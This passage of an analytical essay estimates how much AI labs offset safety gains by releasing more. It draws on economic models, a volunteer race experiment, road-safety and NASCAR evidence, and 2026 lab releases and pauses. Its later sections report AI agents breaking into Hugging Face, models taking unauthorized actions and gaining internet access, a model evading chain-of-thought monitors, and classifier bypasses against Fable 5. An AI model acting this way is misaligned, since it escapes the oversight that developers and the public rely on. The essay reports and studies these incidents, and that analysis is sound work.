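
The top of the fraction captures the first effect and the bottom captures the second. Differentiating with respect to p shows that g falls as p rises if zp² is greater than 1 − 2p. When N labs are level, p is 1/N, and the condition becomes

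z > N(N − 2)

When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the ratio of the prize to the stake is above a threshold, and speed up if it is below. The threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. If the prize is five times the stake, rivals would therefore slow down in a three-lab industry and speed up in a four-lab one.

Gan's main case has three labs and a prize three times the stake, which is exactly at the threshold, so the rivals don't react to a very small slowdown but do react to a large one. At z = 3, g peaks at 0.333 when p is one third, and it falls to about 0.30 when the slow lab has almost dropped out and the other two have nearly even odds. The rivals then demand a hazard reduction of about 7.5% for another month of delay, down from 8.25%, and they cut research to 35%.

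With four labs and the same prize, a near-total withdrawal by one lab would raise the others' hurdle from 10.6% to about 11%. The others would like to go faster, but they are already at the 95% cap on research, so they do not respond. The withdrawal cuts the risk from 81% to about 72%, and the fixed baseline is right only because of the cap.

A larger prize makes labs race harder, but it also makes them more likely to ease off when a rival does. An analyst who thinks the winner of the AI race will take nearly everything should therefore be more pessimistic about how hard labs race by default, but more optimistic that one lab's restraint will lead others to ease off. In practice, z is hard to know because it depends on what lab leaders believe about the prize, and they may not agree.

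### A race between pairs of volunteers

Gan models labs that calculate their best response, while Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behave. They paired volunteers recruited online, each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also earned them more right away. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

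The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2. Winners then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. Someone in the 60% group who won after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The researchers had registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. It didn't. They added the 10% group later, after the first players had behaved differently from their model's predictions. That group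 chose Unsafe 64% of the time. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the summary statistics show more Unsafe play at 10%.)

In exploratory regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient was 0.863 in a simpler model, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4 and would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 70%. In the fullest model it was 0.607, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

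The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest model, each step ahead had a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), so each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. But this applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients sum to +0.17, so players who were further ahead took more risks. Without a control for the player's first move, the first coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer statistically significant. In the simpler model, the coefficient is positive.

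Even the finding about opponents depends on the method. A regression that allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play gives a coefficient of 0.282 (p = 0.057), less than half the 0.607. Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs that were aggressive throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the results as the causal effect of one move on the next. A version in which a computer chose the opponent's moves at random would test that effect better.

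If labs did behave like this, they would copy caution as well as risk-taking, so one lab's safeguard would encourage others to add theirs. Because position also affects behaviour, slowing down would have mixed effects. The lab that slowed down would fall behind and feel more tempted to give up its restraint, but its rivals would feel less pressure.

A game like this can show that people respond to a rival's conduct as well as to their own risk, which is a good reason to include copying in a model of labs. But it can't provide an offset share. Companies have boards, investors and lawyers, and much more than £2 at stake. The players also saw every move their opponent made, whereas labs see each other's releases but much less of the safety work behind them. Only winners could suffer a setback in the game, but a catastrophe would hit every lab, which is why Gan's rivals become more cautious when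 they have more to lose. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk people would have taken without one.

### Does safety research help reckless labs?

Some advocates of AI regulation argue that technical safety research can backfire by burdening only the labs that take it seriously. The argument has four premises:

1. Labs with more capable models improve faster, because those models attract investment and help with research.
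2. Cautious labs develop more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without government enforcement, cautious labs adopt more of the safeguards that researchers recommend.

On this view, each new safeguard slows the cautious labs a little more, and the delays add up until a reckless lab leads. Strong safety research with weak regulation would therefore produce a more reckless leader than little research and little regulation.

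The second premise depends on what the research produces. Research that reveals a new danger gives a cautious lab more to check and probably slows it down. But if the lab is already holding a model back for lack of a safeguard, research that provides one lets it release sooner. That helps the cautious lab keep up, but if only cautious labs adopt new safeguards, the safeguards go where they are least likely to reduce risk. In the earlier example, a safeguard was worth 6 points at a lab that would have released anyway and −3 points at a lab that would have held back.

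Mark Zuckerberg of Meta makes nearly the opposite claim about competition. He said in September 2026 that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). He argues that customers won't want agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause (Business Standard, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). This is plausible for failures that customers notice, but much less convincing for a small chance of catastrophe, because customers can't see that risk and no company could pay for the damage.

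So far, caution doesn't seem to have ruined any lab commercially. Anthropic presents itself as a safety-focused lab, and in *AI #167* the blogger Zvi put its revenue at $44 billion a year in May 2026 and reported new deals for computing power with Google and SpaceX. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, when Anthropic went public in November, its latest model was level with OpenAI's on one capability index and three points ahead on another. But people who argue that caution hurts a lab commercially can point to the US government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which stopped federal contractors from using its products.

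Anthropic is only one company, though, and it might have grown even faster if it had been less cautious. Its decision to drop its unconditional commitment to pause suggests a different version of the argument, in which cautious labs keep up by becoming less cautious, a change that an analyst would miss by looking only at which lab was in the lead.

Total risk doesn't have to rise when a reckless lab takes the lead. When one of Gan's labs slows to 0.06%, one of the two faster labs almost certainly wins, yet the risk falls by 18 points because labs going at the same speed contribute equally to the hazard in his model, so slowing any of them helps. If only the leading labs' systems were dangerous, one lab's slowdown would achieve nothing unless its rivals responded. If they slowed to 35%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 71%. If they sped up instead, the slowdown would increase the risk.

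The argument is therefore strongest for expensive safeguards that only cautious labs adopt, when most of the danger comes from the leading lab. It supports enforcing safeguards more than doing less research, since a regulator can't require a test that nobody has invented.

### What rivals promised after Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the development of their most capable models. *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026) reports his view that gaining one or two years before models reach critical capabilities could substantially reduce the risk. He also proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, and Anthropic committed on its own to allowing this.

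Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call within hours. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators by giving outsiders continuous access similar to an employee's. Musk wrote only that "Dario is right."

Zuckerberg replied three days later that each lab already had enough reason to act on its own. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safer. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote, as quoted in the Associated Press's *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He also said Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas and devoted the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people. In Gan's terms, the last claim concerns Meta's research share. If it is true, Meta was never racing at full speed. Outsiders would need figures to check the claim.

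Antitrust law is also an obstacle to copying a slowdown. Amodei had asked for antitrust permission so that rivals could coordinate on a slower pace. Thomas reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. A lab can let in evaluators without coordinating with competitors, which may be why OpenAI matched that part of the proposal first.

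### What they have done since

OpenAI acted on its pledge two months later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest staff commitment any of them has specified. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo can publicly disclose the limits on its work.

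The access is real, but it isn't what Altman promised. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property, and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds several other limits:

- METR will examine one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed.
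- Transluce has six weeks, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Zvi is still glad the pilots are happening and hopes they will lead to something broader. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the arrangement a retreat from the September pledge.

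In the two-lab example, an analyst who took Altman's pledge at face value would use the row in which B copies the safeguard, with an offset share of −1. If the pilots deliver only a third of the benefit of full copying, B's risk falls from 5 points to 4, and the offset share is −0.33. It isn't clear that Anthropic should get credit for even that much, because OpenAI might have invited evaluators in anyway. OpenAI's announcement linked the pilots to the White House Accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* points out, and the company was also under pressure after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

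There is less sign that anyone copied the call for a slower pace. OpenAI did withhold GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September because of alignment failures. *AI #188* by Zvi reports that Google was rolling out Gemini 4 Argon at about the same time, but Google had presumably planned that release long before, so it is weak evidence of how Google responds to a rival's restraint. By 19 November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released further models. They may still have moved more slowly than they would have without the call, but we can't tell that from their releases. No leading lab has publicly committed to a much lower research share and kept to it, as Gan's first lab does, so his prediction that rivals would ease off remains untested.

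The proposals have become more specific. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs agree not to exceed a common capability limit until they can monitor their models better. One way he proposed to measure capability is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Amodei followed with a second essay. Zvi describes it in *AI #197* as a five-part plan for legislation, along with steps Anthropic has already taken alone.

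Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that Pachocki's essay announced no agreement between companies and no rule in force. It also points out that labs test perplexity on different data and can make a model more capable after its initial training without changing its perplexity score. A lab could therefore respect a limit on perplexity and still pull ahead of its rivals, who would have to guess whether it had slowed down at all.

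## What road safety, motor racing and other fields show about the size of the offset

Models of AI labs can produce offset shares from below zero to almost 2, depending on the modeller's assumptions. Researchers in road safety and motor racing have decades of accident records to use instead. These records can show a measure's total effect, but calculating an offset share also requires the direct effect, which usually has to come from engineering tests, and few studies have good figures for both.

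### Peltzman's full offset and its critics

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made car safety features compulsory, including seat belts for every occupant, an energy-absorbing steering column, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The engineering estimate that Peltzman questioned amounts to a cut in deaths of about a sixth, but his most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". With a total effect of zero, the offset share is 1.

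The share would still be 1 if the engineers had misjudged the size of the direct effect, as long as the features did some good. But if the features did no good, deaths would also have stayed the same even if people drove as before. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, describe many researchers who concluded that the standards saved no lives and inferred that safer cars led to more dangerous driving. That inference needs separate evidence about how people drove.

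Peltzman saw a change in who died and concluded that extra deaths outside cars had cancelled the lives saved inside them. Suppose that 100 drivers and 20 pedestrians die each year, and that new safety features would cut drivers' deaths to 80 if everyone drove as before. If drivers take more risks and have 20% more crashes of every kind, 96 drivers and 24 pedestrians die, and the total is still 120. The drivers are still slightly safer than before, so they have no reason to regret the change. An analyst who counted only drivers would put the offset share at 0.8 instead of 1.

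The summary of Peltzman's monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) makes a weaker claim, that the evidence is "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". This is compatible with a much smaller offset.

Robertson (1977) reexamined Peltzman's data in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* and found numerous errors. Peltzman's model failed to predict death rates even for the years before regulation, which is a serious problem because he used it to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. An endogenous baseline is no better than a fixed one if the model behind it is wrong.

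Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, then used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 to estimate that the federal standards prevented some 37,000 deaths in those years. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman reported. Drivers may still have taken some extra risks, but better brakes, which protect pedestrians directly, could have hidden the effect. The 37,000 is a total effect, so it doesn't give an offset share by itself.

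According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), most other tests found some offsetting, but those tests used aggregate data. National totals can't show whether the drivers of the safer cars were the ones hitting more pedestrians.

### Seat-belt laws

Seat belts are a cleaner test, because a belt has no direct effect on anyone outside the car. If more pedestrians die when more drivers buckle up, riskier driving is a likely explanation.

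Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, studied the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, when almost all of them introduced belt laws. They followed each state over time and used only the changes in belt use that came from the laws. Deaths inside cars fell by about 0.13% for each 1% rise in belt use, while the rise in deaths outside cars was not statistically significant. Accident counts from 17 states showed no significant increase either. In the raw data, deaths outside cars were higher where more people wore belts, which appears to support Peltzman, but people are also more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous.

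The US government had estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav estimate 1,500 to 3,000. They attribute the gap to how the government measured belt use, which it inferred from drivers in fatal accidents instead of from roadside surveys. The gap would imply an offset share between 0.46 and 0.73 only if the government's figure were the direct effect and Cohen and Einav's were the total effect. *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (1993) points out that most earlier evidence of offsetting was indirect. Some of it was a similar gap between engineers' and economists' estimates, which could come from a mistake by the engineers as well as from a change in driving.

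Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, replicated the study and extended it to 2019. They found that laws allowing police to stop drivers just for not wearing a belt cut deaths inside cars by 5–9%. Most of their estimates show no clear change in deaths outside cars, though a few show a rise, mainly those that give more weight to states with larger populations.

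"No clear change" covers a wide range of possible effects. One of the main estimates is a 4% fall in deaths outside cars, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly a 21% fall to a 13% rise. A 13% rise would cancel nearly 30% of the estimated lives saved inside cars. The 5–9% already includes any extra crashes that killed occupants, so those deaths wouldn't show up separately. A full offset therefore looks unlikely for seat belts, but a partial one could easily go unnoticed.

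Both studies also measure deaths per mile driven, so neither would count the extra deaths as an offset if belts led people to drive further. A per-release measure would likewise miss the offset if an AI lab responded to a safeguard by releasing more models.

Other researchers have watched drivers directly. When Newfoundland began enforcing a belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%. Observers there and in Nova Scotia, which had no such law, recorded speeds, following distances, stopping at amber lights and left turns in front of oncoming traffic. Driving changed about the same amount in both provinces, except that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways. But a 1994 experiment with instruments in the car found that people drove faster and less carefully when belted.

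### NASCAR and Formula One

NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, is closer to a race between AI labs, because drivers gain by beating each other and the organisers impose the same safety equipment on everyone. It is also easier to study than ordinary traffic. Sobel told Insurance Journal (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007) that he and Nesbit could compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer.

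Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR races from 1972 to 1993. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) quotes their main result, that a 10% improvement in safety leads to about 2% more reckless driving. Sobel and Nesbit also followed five drivers with long careers, who had more accidents as their cars became safer, though total injuries still fell.

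This gives an offset share if we assume that "10% safer" means a crash is 10% less likely to injure the driver, and that 2% more reckless driving means 2% more crashes. Injuries then fall to 0.90 × 1.02, or 91.8% of their old level. The direct effect is a 10% reduction and the total effect is an 8.2% reduction, so the offset share is 0.18. In general, if a measure cuts the chance of injury in a crash by a fraction s, and the number of crashes rises by a fraction e × s, the offset share is e(1 − s).

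A later study by Andrew Maness, which the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014) describes, covers 662 races from 1994 to 2013. It found up to 3.8% more recklessness for a 10% improvement in safety. On the same assumptions:

| Increase in crashes when each crash is 10% safer | Fall in injuries | Offset share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Sobel and Nesbit) | 8.2% | 0.18 |
| 3.8% (Maness, highest estimate) | 6.6% | 0.34 |
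| 11.1% | 0% | 1 |

On these figures, NASCAR drivers offset only a fifth to a third of the safety gain, which is fairly small for a sport in which going slightly faster can win the race. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* describes the evidence for a large effect in NASCAR as especially strong, but these figures are strong evidence only that drivers respond, not that the response is large.

The figures cover only drivers. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, treated a major NASCAR safety rule as a natural experiment and found strong evidence that it led to more accidents on the track and more risk to spectators and pit crews. An offset share that included these effects would have to add up injuries to drivers, crews and spectators on a common scale. It would be higher than a share for drivers alone, because head restraints protect only the drivers who wear them.

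Formula One seems to have had a much larger offset. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which implies an offset share of about 1. Drivers responded more strongly to changes that made a crash less likely to kill them than to safety changes in general. So a highly competitive activity can have an offset share near 0.2 or near 1. Formula One drivers of the 1960s may have been holding back more because a crash was so dangerous, but comparing two sports in different decades can't establish that.

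### Brakes, helmets and parachutes

Researchers followed part of a Munich taxi fleet for three years. Half the taxis had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard, and the cars were otherwise identical. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the brakes would have prevented some accidents had drivers not changed how they drove, the offset share was about 1, with a wide margin of error.

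Studies in Canada, Denmark and Germany suggest how this could happen. Drivers with anti-lock brakes tended to go faster, follow more closely and brake later. The evidence of an offset is stronger for brakes than for seat belts, perhaps because drivers can feel better brakes on every trip and use them to save time, whereas a belt does nothing until a crash or sudden stop.

The effect of anti-lock brakes also depends on the type of accident. A 2004 study found that they reduced the risk of collisions between vehicles by 18% but raised the risk of running off the road by 35%, a difference that a single offset share would hide. For motorcycles, a 2010 study found that models with anti-lock brakes were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash, although careful riders may be more likely to buy them.

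Bicycle helmet research mostly measures behaviour rather than injuries, so it can't supply an offset share. In one experiment, adults who normally wore helmets cycled more slowly without one. Adults who didn't normally wear helmets rode at the same speed either way, so a law requiring helmets might not make them ride faster. Drivers may respond instead. In an English study of 2,500 passing vehicles, drivers left a cyclist 8.5 cm less room when he wore a helmet. A critic replied that they still left more than a metre and that the difference didn't matter for safety, and researchers have argued about it since.

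The results in medicine are mixed too. A review of 15 studies found that circumcision, which lowers the risk of catching HIV, did not make men who have sex with men more likely to skip condoms or have multiple partners. But there is some evidence that people taking preventive HIV drugs use condoms less, which exposes them to infections that the drugs don't stop. A safeguard against AI-assisted bioweapons could similarly lead a lab to release a model that is better at hacking, and an analyst who counted only biological risk would miss the added risk from hacking.

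Skydiving may be the best parallel to a lab that responds to safety by building something more powerful. Parachutes have become far more reliable, yet the death rate per participant has stayed roughly constant, largely because many skydivers now choose small, fast canopies and more of them die landing at high speed. That looks like an offset share near 1, but nobody has a comparison group of skydivers who kept the old canopies, and the people who take up the sport may also have changed.

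### Why a short study can get the offset wrong

Drivers need time to notice that cars have become safer and to change their habits. Trammell suggests they might learn it from seeing fewer friends injured or from repeated advertisements. Governments may later raise speed limits. A study that ends after a year could correctly find no offset so far and still be a poor guide to the next ten years.

Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967 shows that a response can be temporary. The change made driving feel more dangerous, and insurance claims fell by 40%. Claims were back to normal after about six weeks, but deaths took around two years to return to their old level, so an estimate of how long the caution lasted would depend on whether a researcher counted claims or deaths.

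A short study can also overestimate the offset. When NASCAR introduced a safer car in 2007, Nesbit predicted in Jayski's *Study* (2007) that crashes would rise while drivers got used to it, then settle at a level still higher than before. Someone who counted crashes only in the first few races would have blamed recklessness for some that happened because drivers were still learning to handle the car.

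The benefit of seat belt laws shows no sign of wearing off over time. In one of Anderson and colleagues' analyses, deaths inside cars were 4.5% lower in the year a law took effect and 8.1% lower after four or more years. Drivers could still have been slowly compensating while something else, such as better enforcement, added to the benefit, but not by enough to reverse the trend.

The response to a levee can take much longer. People build homes on the land it protects, perhaps over decades, and if the levee fails, the flood does more damage than it would have without one. Until then, anyone who counts floods will find no offset.

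### How far AI labs resemble drivers

Competition probably makes offsets larger, and frontier labs compete. Trammell thinks NASCAR drivers are further below the capability ceiling than airline passengers, because going a little faster may win them the race. His extreme case is heroin, which is apparently more enjoyable than alcohol but has far fewer users because it is so dangerous. Making it safe could increase its use enormously. A lab holding back a very profitable model would be in a similar position, while a lab already going as fast as it could would be more like an airline.

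Labs also know about their own safeguards and test them before release, so most AI safeguards are more like anti-lock brakes than like the hidden door beams that Evans expected drivers to ignore. Safety work that also makes a model more reliable in everyday use should be especially likely to be offset, because the lab regularly benefits from it.

Like a driver who endangers pedestrians, a lab imposes most of the risk of a catastrophe on other people. This can make the offset larger or smaller, depending on whom a safety measure protects. A seat belt protects the driver, who can then drive faster and put pedestrians at more risk. A softer bonnet protects only the pedestrian, so a driver who wasn't slowing down for pedestrians anyway has no reason to speed up. Similarly, a safeguard that protects a lab from lawsuits and embarrassment could lead it to release more, while the public bears the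 remaining risk. A safeguard that mainly reduces a danger the lab was ignoring should have a smaller offset.

It is harder to say how quickly labs adjust. They can change access to an existing model in a day, but a larger training run takes months, and regulators may take years to relax a rule. An offset measured soon after a new safeguard would therefore mostly reflect deployment decisions.

None of these offset shares transfers directly to AI. Road researchers can count deaths, compare dozens of states and use crash tests to estimate how well a seat belt protects people if they don't change how they drive. There has been no AI catastrophe to count, and any estimate of a safeguard's direct effect on the chance of one is a guess. The few frontier labs watch each other closely, so a lab without a safeguard isn't an independent control for a lab with one. A lab can also respond to a safeguard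 by building a system with dangers that nobody has seen before, whereas a driver who takes more risks is still driving much the same car.

The NASCAR figures, 0.18 to 0.34, are close to the quarter to a third in Gan's model of racing labs, but Gan's result comes from assumed inputs, and neither calculation is evidence for the other. Road research suggests that people usually offset less than half of a safety gain. An analyst who claims that an AI safeguard will backfire completely should therefore explain why labs would respond more strongly than most drivers do. But as Trammell and Sobel both point out, people would surely drive more carefully with a spike on the steering wheel, so an analyst who assumes an offset of exactly zero also needs a reason, such as evidence that the labs won't notice the safeguard or were never holding back.

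## What AI labs' releases and pauses show about the size of the offset

The leading AI labs announce what they release, and since April 2026 they have also written a good deal about what they hold back. If labs offset safety gains, we would expect them to hold something back until a safeguard is ready, then release it sooner or more widely than they would have without the safeguard. Anthropic and OpenAI both appear to have done this in 2026. It is much harder to tell how much of the safety gain they used up.

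### From Claude Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, saying that it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In its technical report on the model, Anthropic said it had decided against a general release because of the large increase in capabilities. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix their own flaws first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company planned to eventually give the public a model this capable, after developing safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs and trying them on a weaker model. It began that trial with Opus 4.7 nine days after the announcement, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails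 unreleased Mythos* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a model of this class | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Not good enough for a general release |
| 16 April | The same organisations | Anthropic starts testing cyber safeguards on Opus 4.7 |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, once they meet security requirements | Still not good enough |
| 9 June | Everyone, through Fable 5 | New classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry |
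| 12 June | Nobody could use Fable 5, after a government order | The same classifiers |
| 1 July | Everyone again | An extra classifier for a newly reported bypass |

Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When one flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to its existing partners. At launch, Anthropic called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours searching without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short test.

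By its own account, Anthropic held the model back because it was dangerous and released it because the safeguards made it less dangerous. It wanted to release Fable 5 safely "as soon as we could", so it accepted cruder safeguards. The classifiers blocked some harmless requests, and Opus 4.8 handled most questions about biology and chemistry.

With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's cyberattack tests, provided nobody tried to get around the classifiers. But testing the model with the classifiers on and off doesn't compare the release with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of misuse, and the lab responds by giving the model to a thousand times as many people. If the new users attempt misuse as often as the old ones, successful misuse rises tenfold. Members of the public are presumably more likely to attempt a cyberattack than the security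 teams Anthropic had chosen.

However, the baseline was less safe than the restricted release suggests. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that many other developers would have models of this class within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. On that forecast, the capabilities would have reached the public by June 2027 anyway, so Fable 5 brought the danger forward by a year at most. If OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already about as good at hacking in April, as Transformer reported, the extra danger was smaller still. Anthropic's partners had also found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Each one they fix makes every later release from any company a little safer, and the credit for that belongs to the delay rather than the classifiers.

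The order of events is also more complicated than the table suggests. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the safeguards that a general release would need. According to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026), it also promised that release within weeks. The safeguards were ready seven days later. Perhaps the last tests came in that week. But Anthropic seems to have decided roughly when to release before it had finished the safeguards, and it doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch. The planned release may therefore have partly caused the safeguards, so an analyst who sees a safeguard arrive just before a release can't assume that the safeguard caused the release.

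### A safeguard that changed the government's mind

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government was worried about a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

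This case seems to isolate the effect of the safeguards, since they changed while the model stayed the same, but the new classifier may have removed very little risk. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The response to the classifier was the return of a product that Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If the classifier's direct effect was close to zero, only the total effect is worth reporting.

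Anthropic had an interest in calling the bypass minor. It also offered the government more than a classifier, including earlier access to future models and staff to help test them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce. The other promises might have been enough to bring Fable 5 back without the classifier.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

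On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading lab had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

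OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which it now considered good enough. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions. Approved business customers could do common defensive work but couldn't develop exploits, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users would get the model within days.

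If OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework, the safeguards made this release possible. It isn't clear how much sooner the release came as a result, because OpenAI hadn't announced a date.

In OpenAI's own tests on a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. If attackers made the same requests of both models, Astra would be the riskier product only if each successful request to it did more than 4.8 times (41 ÷ 8.5) as much expected damage as one to Sol. That is possible, since Sol had reached only the High threshold. This comparison is rough, and 4.8 isn't a serious estimate, because the models also have other layers of protection and real attackers wouldn't make the same requests of a more capable model. But it's the right kind of comparison, because OpenAI offered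 both products.

Greater capability also weakened one of the safeguards. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Without such instructions, it broke security restrictions less often than Sol. In the earlier examples, a safeguard removes the same share of risk from a more capable model as from a weaker one. If it removes a smaller share from the more capable model, the offset is larger than in those examples.

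### The pauses after the summer's incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached outside systems during tests. Both companies stopped some of their work, much of it reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success.

| Lab | What it stopped | For how long | What it did before restarting |
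|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Several weeks | Added new safeguards |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL | Several weeks for most of it | Deployed a monitoring classifier |
| OpenAI | RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Secured its research systems and extended monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Met new safety and security requirements |
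| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | Fixed flaws and cut off internet access |

Anthropic described its pauses in a post on 31 August, which Axios covered in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Reuters reported the same day that outside cyber testing had resumed. Most of the RL training had also resumed, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says some high-risk training was still on hold until it had a manual review or a better classifier.

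OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Before restarting on 1 October, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages rather than a live connection (The Hans India, *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*).

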